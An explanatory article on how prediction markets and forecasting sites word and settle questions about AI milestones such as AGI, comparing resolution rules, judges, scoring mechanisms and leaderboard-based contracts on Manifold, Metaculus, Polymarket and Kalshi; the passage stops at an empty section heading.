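# How prediction markets decide whether an AI milestone has been reached

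## How a forecasting question is settled, and one market on AGI

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade shares in the answer to a question about the future. On a yes-or-no question, each YES share pays a fixed sum, say one dollar, if the answer is yes, and nothing otherwise. A NO share pays if the answer is no. Resolution is the decision that settles the question as YES, NO or void. Until then, traders can buy and sell shares at the market price.

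Suppose a YES share costs q dollars and a trader believes the chance of a YES resolution is p. The trader expects the share to pay p dollars on average, so buying it gains p − q. A NO share costs 1 − q and gains q − p on average. Manifold, one of the larger market sites, gives the example of a share that costs $0.50 when the true chance is 60%, so each purchase earns ten cents on average. Buying pushes the price up, and traders have an incentive to keep buying until the price matches the probability they believe. That is why people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%.

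Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Prediction Market FAQ* makes the same case by supposing the opposite. If a market did consistently worse than the best expert, anyone could get rich by betting on that expert's opinion. This argument depends on people with enough money bothering to bet, so it is weaker for small markets and for questions that take ten years to settle while the stake sits idle. A share pays out according to the resolution, so its price estimates the chance that somebody will declare the answer to be YES under the written rule. This can differ from the chance that the event itself happens, which matters a good deal for AI milestones.

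Manifold runs on play money called mana (written Ṁ), which nobody can convert to cash. Any user can open a market, and its creator normally resolves it. Metaculus is not strictly a market, because forecasters stake nothing. They enter probabilities directly and receive a score for accuracy once the site's administrators have resolved the question. Its published forecast is a median that gives recent entries more weight. Polymarket and Kalshi take real money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column from early 2026, prediction markets have grown from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume, much of it on sport. A Kalshi employee decides whether events satisfy a rule, while Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency token.

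Closing a market on Manifold stops trading but does not resolve the market. The creator then picks the answer, or occasionally a percentage between YES and NO, and the site pays one mana for every correct share. Creators may use their own judgement. Moderators step in when a resolution is plainly wrong, but Manifold instructs them not to change one that is "defensible, even if poorly". When the creator is inactive and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on one reading, or they annul the market. Annulment returns every stake and takes back any profit traders made by selling early. Metaculus administrators void a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed.

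### Two markets on one definition

In October 2025 a Manifold user called AdamK opened two markets on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the general competence of a human being. AdamK used a definition from a paper that had just appeared, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). *A Definition of AGI* compares AI systems with a well-educated adult and gives each an AGI Score from 0 to 100%, the sum of its scores on ten equally weighted abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 58%.

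The larger of the two markets is Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* To count, a model needs an AGI Score "eventually judged to be above 95%". Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the word AGI for 100%, so AdamK's threshold is a little more lenient than theirs. It still excludes any model with a large gap in one ability. Each ability contributes at most ten points, so a model must earn more than five on every ability, and a model that scores zero on one can reach at most 90%. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience.

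The developer must also have released the model, which AdamK defines as making it "deployed and accessible to customers external to the AI developer". A system that a company uses only internally does not count, however capable it is. A system sold to a handful of corporate clients seems to count, since AdamK set no minimum number of customers. The release date decides which years resolve YES, even if the model receives its score later.

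AdamK accepts a score from the definition's authors, or from a third party whose scoring is "credibly commensurate" with how the authors first scored GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both options are vague. The paper has 33 authors, and the rule leaves open whether one of them could score a model alone. The third party could be nearly anyone, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify a collection of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and write that anyone can assess these by hand. It is also unclear whether a developer grading its own model counts as a third party, though most readers would probably think not.

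The evaluator must announce the score within six months of the model's release. If nobody does, the release does not count, because AdamK made NO the outcome in every case that fails the conditions. A model good enough to pass could therefore fail to resolve the market to YES because no suitable evaluator announced a score in time.

The market has six answers, each a year, and an answer resolves YES if a qualifying release comes before that year begins ("by" means "before", as AdamK confirmed to a trader). One release settles several answers together. If a company released a qualifying model in July 2027, the answer 2027 would be NO and all the later years YES. The prices are therefore cumulative and should rise with the year. Manifold showed the following on two dates in late 2025:

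| Qualifying release before the start of | 30 October 2025 | 14 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% | 12% |
| 2028 | 26% | 19% |
| 2029 | 35% | 30% |
| 2030 | 42% | 44% |
| 2032 | 60% | 60% |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% |

Subtracting one row from the next gives the chance of a release between the two dates. The December prices imply a 7% chance of a release in 2027, 11% in 2028 and 14% in 2029, and a 30% chance of no qualifying release before 2035.

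Only eleven people had traded by either date. Between the two dates, the 2027 and 2028 answers each lost seven points on trades of about 2,000 mana, the amount two new accounts receive for free on joining, so the prices are weak evidence. They are also well below what Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, expected. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives his forecast for the public release of a model scoring above 95% as a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In December the market stood at 30% for the end of 2028. The prices don't show how much of this gap may come from disagreement about AI and how much may come from the market's rule. Khoja was forecasting only the release of a model with that score, while a trader must also forecast whether an acceptable evaluator will publish the score in time.

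AdamK's other market, Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, has the same conditions for AGI but uses its release as the deadline. Traders forecast whether other events will happen first, whereas in the market on years they forecast whether AGI will be released by a set date. A high price for an event can mean that traders expect it soon, or that they expect AGI late.

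On 6 December 2025, traders gave the highest probability, 64%, to the release of a model that scores above 45% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. They gave a score above 65% a 50% chance. They gave Anthropic a 61% chance of activating ASL-4, a level on the company's scale of safety precautions, and a 46% chance of activating ASL-5. They put the chance that the evaluation group METR, or an equally credible body, would find that some AI system could sustain itself indefinitely at 54%. The lowest probability, 24%, was for OpenAI announcing AGI in the sense that matters for its agreement with Microsoft.

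Each of these answers needs its own rule, and AdamK drafted some more precisely than others. One answer, at 48%, is that US unemployment exceeds 10% "for any reason", so no one has to establish the cause. Another, at 34%, is that US economic growth exceeds 6% for two consecutive quarters, "attributed primarily to AI", but it is unclear who would decide that.

Seven people had traded on the events, with 270 mana in all, and the prices were the same as Manifold had shown on 1 November. Both markets were still open on 9 June 2026. By then, according to the page for AdamK in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, the market on years had 11 traders and about 11,000 mana of trading, and the market on events had 9 traders and about 4,000 mana. For comparison, Metaculus had 755 forecasters in July 2026 on a single question about the top score on ARC-AGI-2, an AI benchmark. AdamK's pair is interesting much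 more for its wording, which is careful by the standards of AGI markets, than for its prices.

### Four choices in every rule

A resolution rule specifies which facts settle a forecasting question and how. Its writer has to choose a measure, a judge, a time window and a procedure for doubtful cases.

How a forecasting question resolves depends on the measure it uses. AdamK used a published score, and others have used parts of the same one. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, would accept eight of its ten points for long-term memory storage as a breakthrough in continual learning. Two questions about "AGI" that use different measures can be about different events. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this point about a question with a robotics requirement. Even if an AI could do every purely intellectual task that a human can, that question would stay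 open until robots met the requirement. A looser question could resolve years earlier, including when forecasters agree about the technology.

Some creators distrust all fixed measures. The creator of Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* did not want to be stuck with a definition that violated the spirit of the question. The market instead centres on a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over a remote employee's job. The creator told users not to trade until they had asked enough clarifying questions.

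The judge who decides the outcome need not be the person who tests the model. In AdamK's markets, an author or a third party produces the score. AdamK, as creator, then decides whether the score meets the rule, including whether a stranger's evaluation was "credibly commensurate". The vaguer the rule, the more traders end up forecasting the judge's decision. In the discussion under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one trader says that whoever asks the creator for a ruling has an advantage, because they have probably worked out beforehand how each possible reply should move the price. The same trader saw "lots of profit", and lots of loss, in guessing at the creator's psychology in that market, which was eventually annulled.

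People make mistakes even in setting a question's time window. Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* resolves YES if a credible announcement of AGI comes after 31 December 2027, and NO if none comes by the end of 2027. If a laboratory first announces AGI in 2028, both conditions hold, so the answer is both YES and NO. If the announcement comes in 2026, neither condition holds. AdamK's rule avoids this problem by making NO the default, but it needs two time limits, one for the release and one for the score.

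AdamK wrote no procedure for doubtful cases, so Manifold's general practice applies. In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators to clarify a rule that is too vague or has become outdated. Such a clarification changes the text on which people have already bet mana. The only other recourse is the moderators, who tolerate defensible resolutions. Metaculus is stricter. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, keeps to a reasonable reading of the written text where it can, and voids the question where the outcome does not clearly fit that text. This protects forecasters who read the rule differently in good faith, but it leaves some questions without an answer.

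Traders use the slang word "rulescuck" for someone who predicted events correctly but lost the bet on a technicality of the rule, as Astral Codex Ten explains. One of the column's examples is a Kalshi market on how many people watched the Oscars in March 2025. Kalshi had promised to settle the market once a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a number within minutes, without warning that it was preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first number, so the traders who had bet on the correct figure lost.

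In January 2026, a dispute arose over the meaning of "invasion" after American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Holders of YES shares in a Polymarket question on an American invasion expected to collect, but Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory, and the question resolved NO. The column treats nearly all its cases as honest ambiguity, on the ground that nobody can specify every possible situation in advance.

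AdamK's market could also produce rulescucks. A trader could buy the answer 2029 and lose even though a model with all ten abilities went on sale in 2028, because the only acceptable evaluation came out in the seventh month.

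## What theory says a rule can fix in advance

A question writer can check a draft for some of these problems before trading begins, using a test from decision analysis by Ronald Howard of Stanford University. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, imagines a clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper and instrument reading. An event is clearly defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened. In later teaching, Howard gave the clairvoyant perfect knowledge of the past, present and future, but no judgement. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what a word means, the writer has left something undefined.

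Most of AdamK's rule passes the clairvoyant test, because the clairvoyant knows when a company released a model, what score an evaluator announced, and when. The phrase "credibly commensurate" fails it. Suppose a university group tests a new model on the same ten abilities and gives it 96%, but replaces two tests whose answers had leaked onto the web and allows the model a calculator. The clairvoyant knows every prompt and every mark, but can't tell whether the scoring is commensurate with that of GPT-4 and GPT-5, because AdamK didn't say how much the testing may differ. AdamK also didn't say who has to find the scoring credible.

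Defining "commensurate" as "within two points of what the authors would have given" would not help much, because if the authors never test the model, there is no such score to look up. A writer could instead require the evaluator to rescore GPT-4 and GPT-5 and come within, say, three points of the original 27% and 58%. The clairvoyant could settle that. But an evaluator could still meet this condition with tests that are too easy near the top of the scale, so the new wording is clearer but not necessarily closer to what AdamK meant.

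A question can pass the test and still be hard to settle. A clairvoyant could judge the claim "A company has an unreleased model that scored above 95% in an internal test," but real judges have only the published evidence, and nobody outside the company may be able to see the result.

### What the price estimates

Call the milestone M. In AdamK's case, M is the release, before a given date, of a model that really has the abilities in the definition. A YES resolution can come with or without M, so its probability has two parts:

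P(YES) = P(M) · P(YES | M) + P(not M) · P(YES | not M)

The bar means "given that". P(YES | M) is below 1 because a good enough model may not get an acceptable score in time. P(YES | not M) is above 0 because an evaluator may be too lenient or the creator may make a mistake.

Suppose traders think a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, and that the market has a 70% chance of resolving YES if it is reached and a 2% chance if it is not. The price should then be 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.36. Someone who reads this as a 36% chance of the milestone will be 14 points below the traders' own estimate, even though the traders have made no error.

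Inferring the chance of the milestone from the price is harder, because the price is one number that depends on three unknowns. If P(YES | not M) stays at 0.02, a price of 36 cents fits a 39% chance of the milestone when P(YES | M) is 0.9, and a 71% chance when it is 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to the gap between AdamK's market, at 30% for the end of 2028, and Khoja's forecast of 50%. The rule alone could explain the gap if traders thought a good enough model had a 58% chance of leading to a YES resolution. That looks low, since the people who wrote the definition have an obvious interest in scoring such a model, but it is possible.

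*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain-based markets, makes the same distinction in its formal definition of a market. A resolution function assigns an outcome to each contract, but nothing guarantees that this outcome matches what happened. If a site can annul a question, traders care only about the cases where it doesn't, so the price estimates the chance of YES given that the question resolves.

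### Two markets on Iran

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Polymarket opened a question on whether American forces would enter the country by 30 April. According to the rule text in Accrue's *US forces enter Iran by April 30?*, special forces and entry for humanitarian purposes both counted. The entry had to be deliberate and on land, which excluded pilots who had been shot down. On 3 April, American special forces entered Iran to rescue a downed airman. Somebody disputed the proposed YES, but the question resolved YES on 9 April.

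*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) presents this market, which had $269 million in trading, as one where traders misjudged how the criterion would be read. In its data, the average YES price fell from 0.26 on the day of the rescue to 0.015 two days later, and was near zero when the question resolved YES. But *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission*, by a trading forum's AI bot called Fi, put YES at 99.9% on 5 April. Fi is a weak source, but it would be strange for YES to collapse just after an event that fit the rule's wording. Nechepurenko's prices may be for NO shares. In that case, YES rose from 74% to over 98% in two days, and traders read the rule correctly.

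The market illustrates the price formula under either account. Fi thought most traders associated the question with a full ground invasion. If M is an invasion, the rescue produced a YES without M, and P(YES | not M) was far from negligible. Once the rescue was public, the price depended almost entirely on how traders expected the judges to read the rule. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, calls this "resolution-criteria uncertainty" and knows of no diagnostic that separates it from trading on advance information.

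A second Polymarket question required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the two countries. In June 2026 they announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Critics objected that the agreement included only a 60-day ceasefire and left sanctions and the nuclear programme to later talks, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, which gives a lower figure for the market's size. Even a clairvoyant who knew every clause of the agreement and the date of the next air strike might not know whether this counted as a permanent end to hostilities.

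### Narrow rules, broad rules and incomplete contracts

The rule on entering Iran was narrow enough for a judge to check against news reports, but it covered an event that many traders didn't have in mind. The peace question was closer to what people cared about, but somebody had to interpret a word. Writers of AI questions face the same choice. A threshold on a fixed benchmark is easy to check, but developers may train towards the benchmark until a high score no longer indicates the general ability that made the question interesting. The criterion "can do the job of a remote worker" stays closer to that ability, but a judge has to decide whether an AI meets it.

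*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on forecasting tournaments, lists this "rigor-relevance" trade-off as the first of ten challenges and recommends a portfolio of questions. One difficulty is that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to answer rigorously. The time horizon probably affects the wording too. Someone writing a question for next spring knows which tests will exist then, but if a rule for 2035 depends on one named test, that test may no longer be available.

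Economists study the same problem in the theory of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what happens in every possible circumstance. This happens because the parties can't foresee everything and because spelling out unlikely cases takes more effort than it is worth. It also happens because some facts can be observed by both parties but not proved to a court. An AI milestone that every user recognises but no evaluator has scored would be a fact of this last kind.

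Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract is incomplete, it matters a great deal who holds the right to decide what it leaves open. In their theory this right comes with owning an asset, but in a prediction market the judge holds it, so the choice of judge is as much a part of the rule as the threshold.

Firms with an incomplete contract can often renegotiate, because an amendment may leave both better off. Traders who have already bet against each other are much less able to. Any clarification that raises the value of YES shares lowers the value of NO shares by the same amount, so one side has a reason to object to almost every change.

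In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that, under some conditions, parties to a contract need not describe every contingency in advance if they can foresee the possible payoffs and a later procedure induces them to report honestly what happened. Designers of prediction markets have also proposed procedures to induce honest reports.

### Paying judges who hold shares

A judge who owns YES shares gains from declaring YES. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) accept that judges, whom they call arbiters, may also trade, and propose a mechanism meant to make honesty pay better than lying.

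1. Traders deal with an automated market maker. It charges a fraction f of the most a trader could lose on each new position, which is the price p for a purchase and 1 − p for a short sale.
2. Trading closes. Each arbiter looks into the question and reports YES or NO without seeing the other reports.
3. The mechanism pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays nothing if their reports differ. An arbiter earns k(1 − c) if both report YES, and kc if both report NO.
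4. Each share pays the fraction of arbiters who reported YES. If seven out of ten did, a share pays 70 cents.

The constant k sets the size of the payments, and c corrects a flaw in a flat reward for agreement, under which an arbiter who expected the others to report NO would also report NO, whatever the evidence showed. An arbiter who found YES estimates the chance that another arbiter found YES as μ₁, and an arbiter who found NO estimates it as μ₀. Freeman and colleagues set c halfway between μ₀ and μ₁, so an honest report earns kδ/2 more on average than a false one, where δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

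Now suppose there are m arbiters and one of them holds n shares. Changing one report moves the value of each share by 1/m, so the arbiter can gain at most n/m by lying. Honesty is the better choice if k is at least 2n/(mδ). With ten arbiters and 100 one-dollar shares, the arbiter can gain at most $10 by lying, and k must be at least $20 when δ is 1 and about $67 when δ is 0.3.

The quantity δ measures how clear the question is. It is close to 1 for "Will the Cleveland Cavaliers win the 2016 NBA playoffs?", because anyone who looks up the result expects everyone else to find the same one. It is lower for whether a presidential candidate will lie in a debate. A question that uses the phrase "credibly commensurate" would probably be closer to the debate question. In this model, vaguer questions need higher fees, because the fees must cover the arbiters' pay. In the worst case, where an arbiter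 can buy at the lowest possible price throughout, and if no arbiter risks more than a thousandth of all the money at risk, the fee must be between 4% and 5% for a clear question and about 8.5% when δ is 0.3. Adding arbiters doesn't lower the fee, because it reduces each one's influence and pay in the same proportion.

The proof assumes that the other arbiters are honest, that the designer knows μ₁ and μ₀, and that each arbiter's stake is limited. The limit is hard to enforce when accounts are anonymous, so Freeman and colleagues suggest assigning arbiters only after trading closes. Their model also gives each arbiter one vote, but in the Iran peace dispute, Dina reports, nine token holders controlled half the voting power, so a single large holder could have far more influence than the model allows.

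The main objection is that honesty is not the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by leaving alone. If all the arbiters report YES without looking, they always agree and always get paid. If they all choose whichever answer carries the larger payment, they can earn more than they would by working honestly. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using reputations, or payments that compare reports across several questions. Because their scheme uses fractions, a price of 60 cents is a forecast of the arbiters' opinion, with traders expecting 60% of them to report YES.

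### Settling a market without a judge

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do without judges altogether. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and enters a probability. After every forecast, a random draw ends the market with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. The final k forecasters receive a flat fee, and all the others receive a score for how far they improved on the forecast just before theirs:

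score = r · ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

Here r is the market's last forecast, q is the forecaster's own and q′ is the one just before it. The score uses only these forecasts, so nobody has to establish what happened. Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 scores about +0.17 if the market ends at 0.8, and about −0.17 if it ends at 0.4.

The last forecaster reads the earlier entries, so an early forecaster could exaggerate to sway the final forecast. To limit this, at least k people must forecast between anyone who receives a score and the end. Each brings new information, and the bound on an early forecaster's influence shrinks geometrically as k grows. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium when k is large enough. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays zero, so it is less tempting than the equivalent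 equilibrium among arbiters.

The proof needs five assumptions. Forecasters are risk-neutral and perfectly rational, and all know this about each other. They start from the same beliefs. Different private evidence always leads to different forecasts. Each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the truth. Every piece of evidence is at least slightly informative, and none is overwhelming. Independence looks especially doubtful for AI, where most traders read the same company announcement and the same table of benchmark results, so another twenty forecasters may add very little.

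*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an ordinary market that settles on its own closing price as "a bubble without a fundamental value". One group of researchers settled markets on scientific replications this way when the replications took longer than planned, and the markets turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had believed that real results would decide the payouts, so their accuracy is not evidence that the method works. The design by Srinivasan and colleagues has better incentives than a market that settles on its own closing price, though it also pays people for agreeing with later forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step, and earlier experiments with related mechanisms gave mixed results.

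Even if the mechanism works, the forecasters need to have the same event in mind. If one thinks a commensurate evaluation may include a calculator and another thinks it may not, they are forecasting different events. The last forecast then settles their bets, but it doesn't determine which of them was right.

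## Who is allowed to judge: the rule texts compared

Markets on AI still rely on judges, and rule writers have given the job to very different parties. At one extreme, the judge only has to read a number on a public web page at the right time. At the other, an AI company can settle the question itself by issuing a press release.

### A leaderboard at noon

Polymarket regularly opens markets on which company has the best AI model. "Best" means first on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. Nobody at Polymarket needs an opinion about AI to settle such a market. The October 2025 edition attracted $4.7 million in trading and resolved in Google's favour, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*

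Chatbot Arena offers more than one version of its ranking, so the rule has to specify which one counts. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* uses the text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, with "style control off". Style control is a statistical correction for the advantage that models gain from long, heavily formatted answers. A trader who looks at the page with the correction on may see a different company in first place.

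Polymarket has also changed how it breaks ties. If an xAI model scores 1,502.3 at noon and a Google model scores 1,501.6, the page rounds both to 1,502 and ranks them joint first.

- Under the October 2025 text, the highest score wins, and alphabetical order of company names breaks a tie. Going by the scores on the page, Google wins because G comes before X.
- Under the text for the end of 2026, Polymarket compares ranks first and then scores, including "unrounded, granular values" from the leaderboard's data. xAI wins by 0.7 points, and the alphabet matters only if the unrounded scores are equal too.

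The older text did not mention rounding, so holders of xAI shares could have argued for the exact figures, but the new text removes that ambiguity.

The switch from score to rank probably makes no difference. Chatbot Arena has traditionally defined a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. One model is statistically better than another if the low end of its margin of error is above the high end of the other's. No model can be statistically better than the one with the highest score, so that model always has rank 1. If other models share that rank, the tie-break on score selects the highest-scoring one.

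Markets on individual models need a further tie-break, because one company may enter several versions of the same model. Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20?* breaks ties by comparing the full names, so "claude-opus-4-6" beats "claude-opus-4-6-thinking". Polymarket adds no models to this market after opening it, so if a new model released a week before the check ranks first, the winning answer is "Other".

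If the leaderboard is offline at noon, the market on companies stays open until the page returns. If the page never returns, Polymarket will use "another resolution source", which it doesn't name. According to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, Polymarket's market on whether any model reaches a given score during 2026 instead resolves NO if the leaderboard disappears for good. This rule leaves less to the judge, but the market might then resolve NO only because a website had closed.

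These rules prevent arguments about which model is really best, but they make the voters and the leaderboard's operator the evaluators. A developer can enter a model tuned to please voters, and that model only has to lead the leaderboard at noon.

### Kalshi's contracts and the American regulator

Kalshi writes the same kind of question as a formal contract. Its *TOPMODEL* contract pays if a named model is first on Chatbot Arena at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on a given date. Ties in rank are broken by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release date. *Best AI this week*, a market listing from April 2026, has the same tie-breaks and an instruction for traders to remove style controls. Kalshi doesn't specify whether scores are rounded. If both models in the example above count as having 1,502 points, the one with more votes wins, which will often be the older one. Because Polymarket checks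 two hours later, a leaderboard update at 11 a.m. could give the two exchanges different winners on the same day.

A related contract is much stricter about ties. Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if an organisation has the top-ranked model on any day before a deadline, but not if that model is "tied with another LLM" (large language model). Models often share first place because their margins of error overlap, so the organisation usually needs a clear lead, not just the highest score. Read literally, the contract also wouldn't pay if two of the organisation's own models tied for first, since it doesn't require the other model to come from a rival.

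To settle *AISPIKE*, its market on whether a model reaches a certain score, Kalshi checks the score once a day. Polymarket's equivalent counts a score reached at any moment before the deadline. If a new model reached 1,550 in the afternoon and fell back overnight as more votes came in, that would settle Polymarket's question but not Kalshi's. Both wordings are clear, but a trader who had read only one could easily assume the other meant the same thing.

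Under all three Kalshi contracts, revisions to the leaderboard after expiry don't count. If the operator discovered a week later that someone had bought votes, the payout would stand. This makes settlement final, but a manipulator only has to escape notice until the check. The contracts also give three different web addresses for the same leaderboard, which has evidently moved. Kalshi prepared for this by making the instructions for finding the page non-binding. For at least one contract on coding models, Kalshi used the benchmark site LiveBench instead.

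Staff can still intervene in these mechanical-looking contracts. Kalshi may start a review of an outcome "at its sole discretion" and determine the payouts itself if nobody can establish the leaderboard's value on the day. It also sets an accountability level of $25,000 per trader on each model, above which an exchange can ask questions or restrict a position. That should limit the gain from tampering with the leaderboard, much as a cap on stakes limits the temptation for arbiters in Freeman and colleagues' scheme.

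American law requires an exchange like Kalshi to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange makes the first assessment itself. It certifies a new contract to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and may list it if the CFTC does not object, according to the trade news site InGame. The CFTC has not technically approved the contract, so an AI market's presence on Kalshi is weak evidence that a regulator has examined its resolution rule.

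This may change. In June 2026 the CFTC published *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, a proposal on how it decides whether an event contract is contrary to the public interest, and took comments until 27 July. In its summary, *Rewriting the Rulebook*, the law firm K&L Gates describes the commission as seeking broad authority to decide which contracts are in the public interest or easy to manipulate.

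### Staff who can interpret the question

Metaculus gives its staff far more freedom to judge. Under its competition rules (Metaculus, 2025), it decides every resolution "at its sole discretion". The same rules bar employees and members of their households from entering competitions, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest.

Metaculus has also published how it intends to use this discretion. If a source named in a question becomes "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", Metaculus tries to find a functional equivalent, unless whoever wrote the question has ruled this out. Administrators may clarify an open question, preferably soon after it opens or when the new detail doesn't change its meaning much. Complaints about unclear wording need stronger evidence if they are made after the question has closed. Administrators can reverse a mistaken resolution, but Metaculus doesn't normally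 change prizes it has already announced.

These policies protect forecasters who read a question carefully, but forecasters still have to accept the administrators' view of what is reasonable. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complains that both markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

The site's two best-known questions on AGI show what happens to a detailed rule over several years. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can do four things:

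- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play

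Metaculus accepts a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, so they need not demonstrate it publicly. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. This avoids a great deal of testing, but the initial judgment comes from a company that may want the publicity.

Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, so a judge has to decide what would have won it. Administrators looked at old transcripts, found that judges had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas, and concluded that the test calls for well-informed judges asking hard questions. This is a sensible reading, but a forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have expected an easier test. Language models met the Winograd and SAT requirements long ago. Blockchain News reported that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School counted only the Atari game as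 unmet.

Specialised programs explored the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, but the rule requires the same system to pass all four tests. Few companies have a commercial reason to teach their best chatbot to play the game. The question's resolution date may therefore depend less on AI progress than on when someone runs the test or a developer is willing to state that its model would pass.

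*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has more requirements. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and must be "well-designed to the estimation of Metaculus Admins", according to the copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model Ferrari. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks, later the lead author of AdamK's definition, and pass APPS, a programming benchmark.

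The exam questions and APPS have become obsolete. As models improved, developers moved on to harder tests, and by early 2025 most of the best models had no published result on either. A model could therefore be good enough to pass without the evidence that the rule requires. Administrators could accept a functional equivalent, but they would have to decide what score on the new test corresponds to 90% on the old one, which is the same problem as judging whether a score is "credibly commensurate". The robotics requirement is still current and may well be the last one that a system meets.

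Both questions were still open in July 2026. Metaculus's median date for the weakly general system was then 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the general system, the median was 8 November 2030 and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The two medians had moved in opposite directions. The median for Barnett's question was October 2033 in October 2025, and it moved almost three years earlier over the next nine months. The median for the weakly general system was 16 April 2027 in an earlier Metaculus snapshot from 2025, and it then moved almost five months later. Forecasters thinking only about technology would be unlikely to become more optimistic about the harder system and less optimistic about the easier one. More likely, resolving the easier question depended on a result that nobody was in a hurry to produce.

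Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Barnett's question and resolves "according to the same criteria", but its rules don't require it to follow Metaculus's decision. Each site has its own judge, so the two questions could resolve differently on the same evidence.

### Any credible source

A question writer can accept a result from any respectable source instead of relying on one website. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025) uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The creator accepts either a "peer-reviewed or widely-cited paper" or an "official public leaderboard entry", so the market can still be resolved if any one leaderboard disappears.

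The disadvantage is that YES needs only one favourable source. Suppose five leaderboards each have a 5% chance of wrongly showing a model above the threshold, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In the price formula, each additional acceptable source raises P(YES | M), which is why writers add sources, but it also raises P(YES | not M). A writer could keep most of the benefit by requiring two sources to agree.

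The sources may also be less independent than they look. The market's background text lists "xAI livestreams" among independent test harnesses, although xAI develops models itself. Public leaderboards often repeat self-reported scores, so a developer's own score can reach the judge through a third party's table. The creator excluded human help with the answers once an evaluation has started, but allowed a model to use tools on its own initiative.

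The number of questions is a more serious problem. The rule requires 95% on the "standard 448-question GPQA", but developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A strict judge would reject almost every score developers are likely to publish, while a lenient one would accept a Diamond score on the ground that everyone knew what the creator meant. Manifold's moderators would probably find either resolution defensible.

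The market resolves "Not Applicable" if nobody has verified a qualifying result by 1 January 2030. Its prices are therefore conditional on someone verifying one by then, and the 67% for 2026 leaves out the cases in which no model passes in time.

Another Manifold creator relied on unnamed people. The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve YES if "industry experts" agreed that this had happened. One trader refused to bet because such experts "are biased", and asked for a scientific test instead. Another bet on NO because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system, evidently assuming that the experts would apply the fine print from Metaculus, which the market linked to.

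### When the announcement is the event

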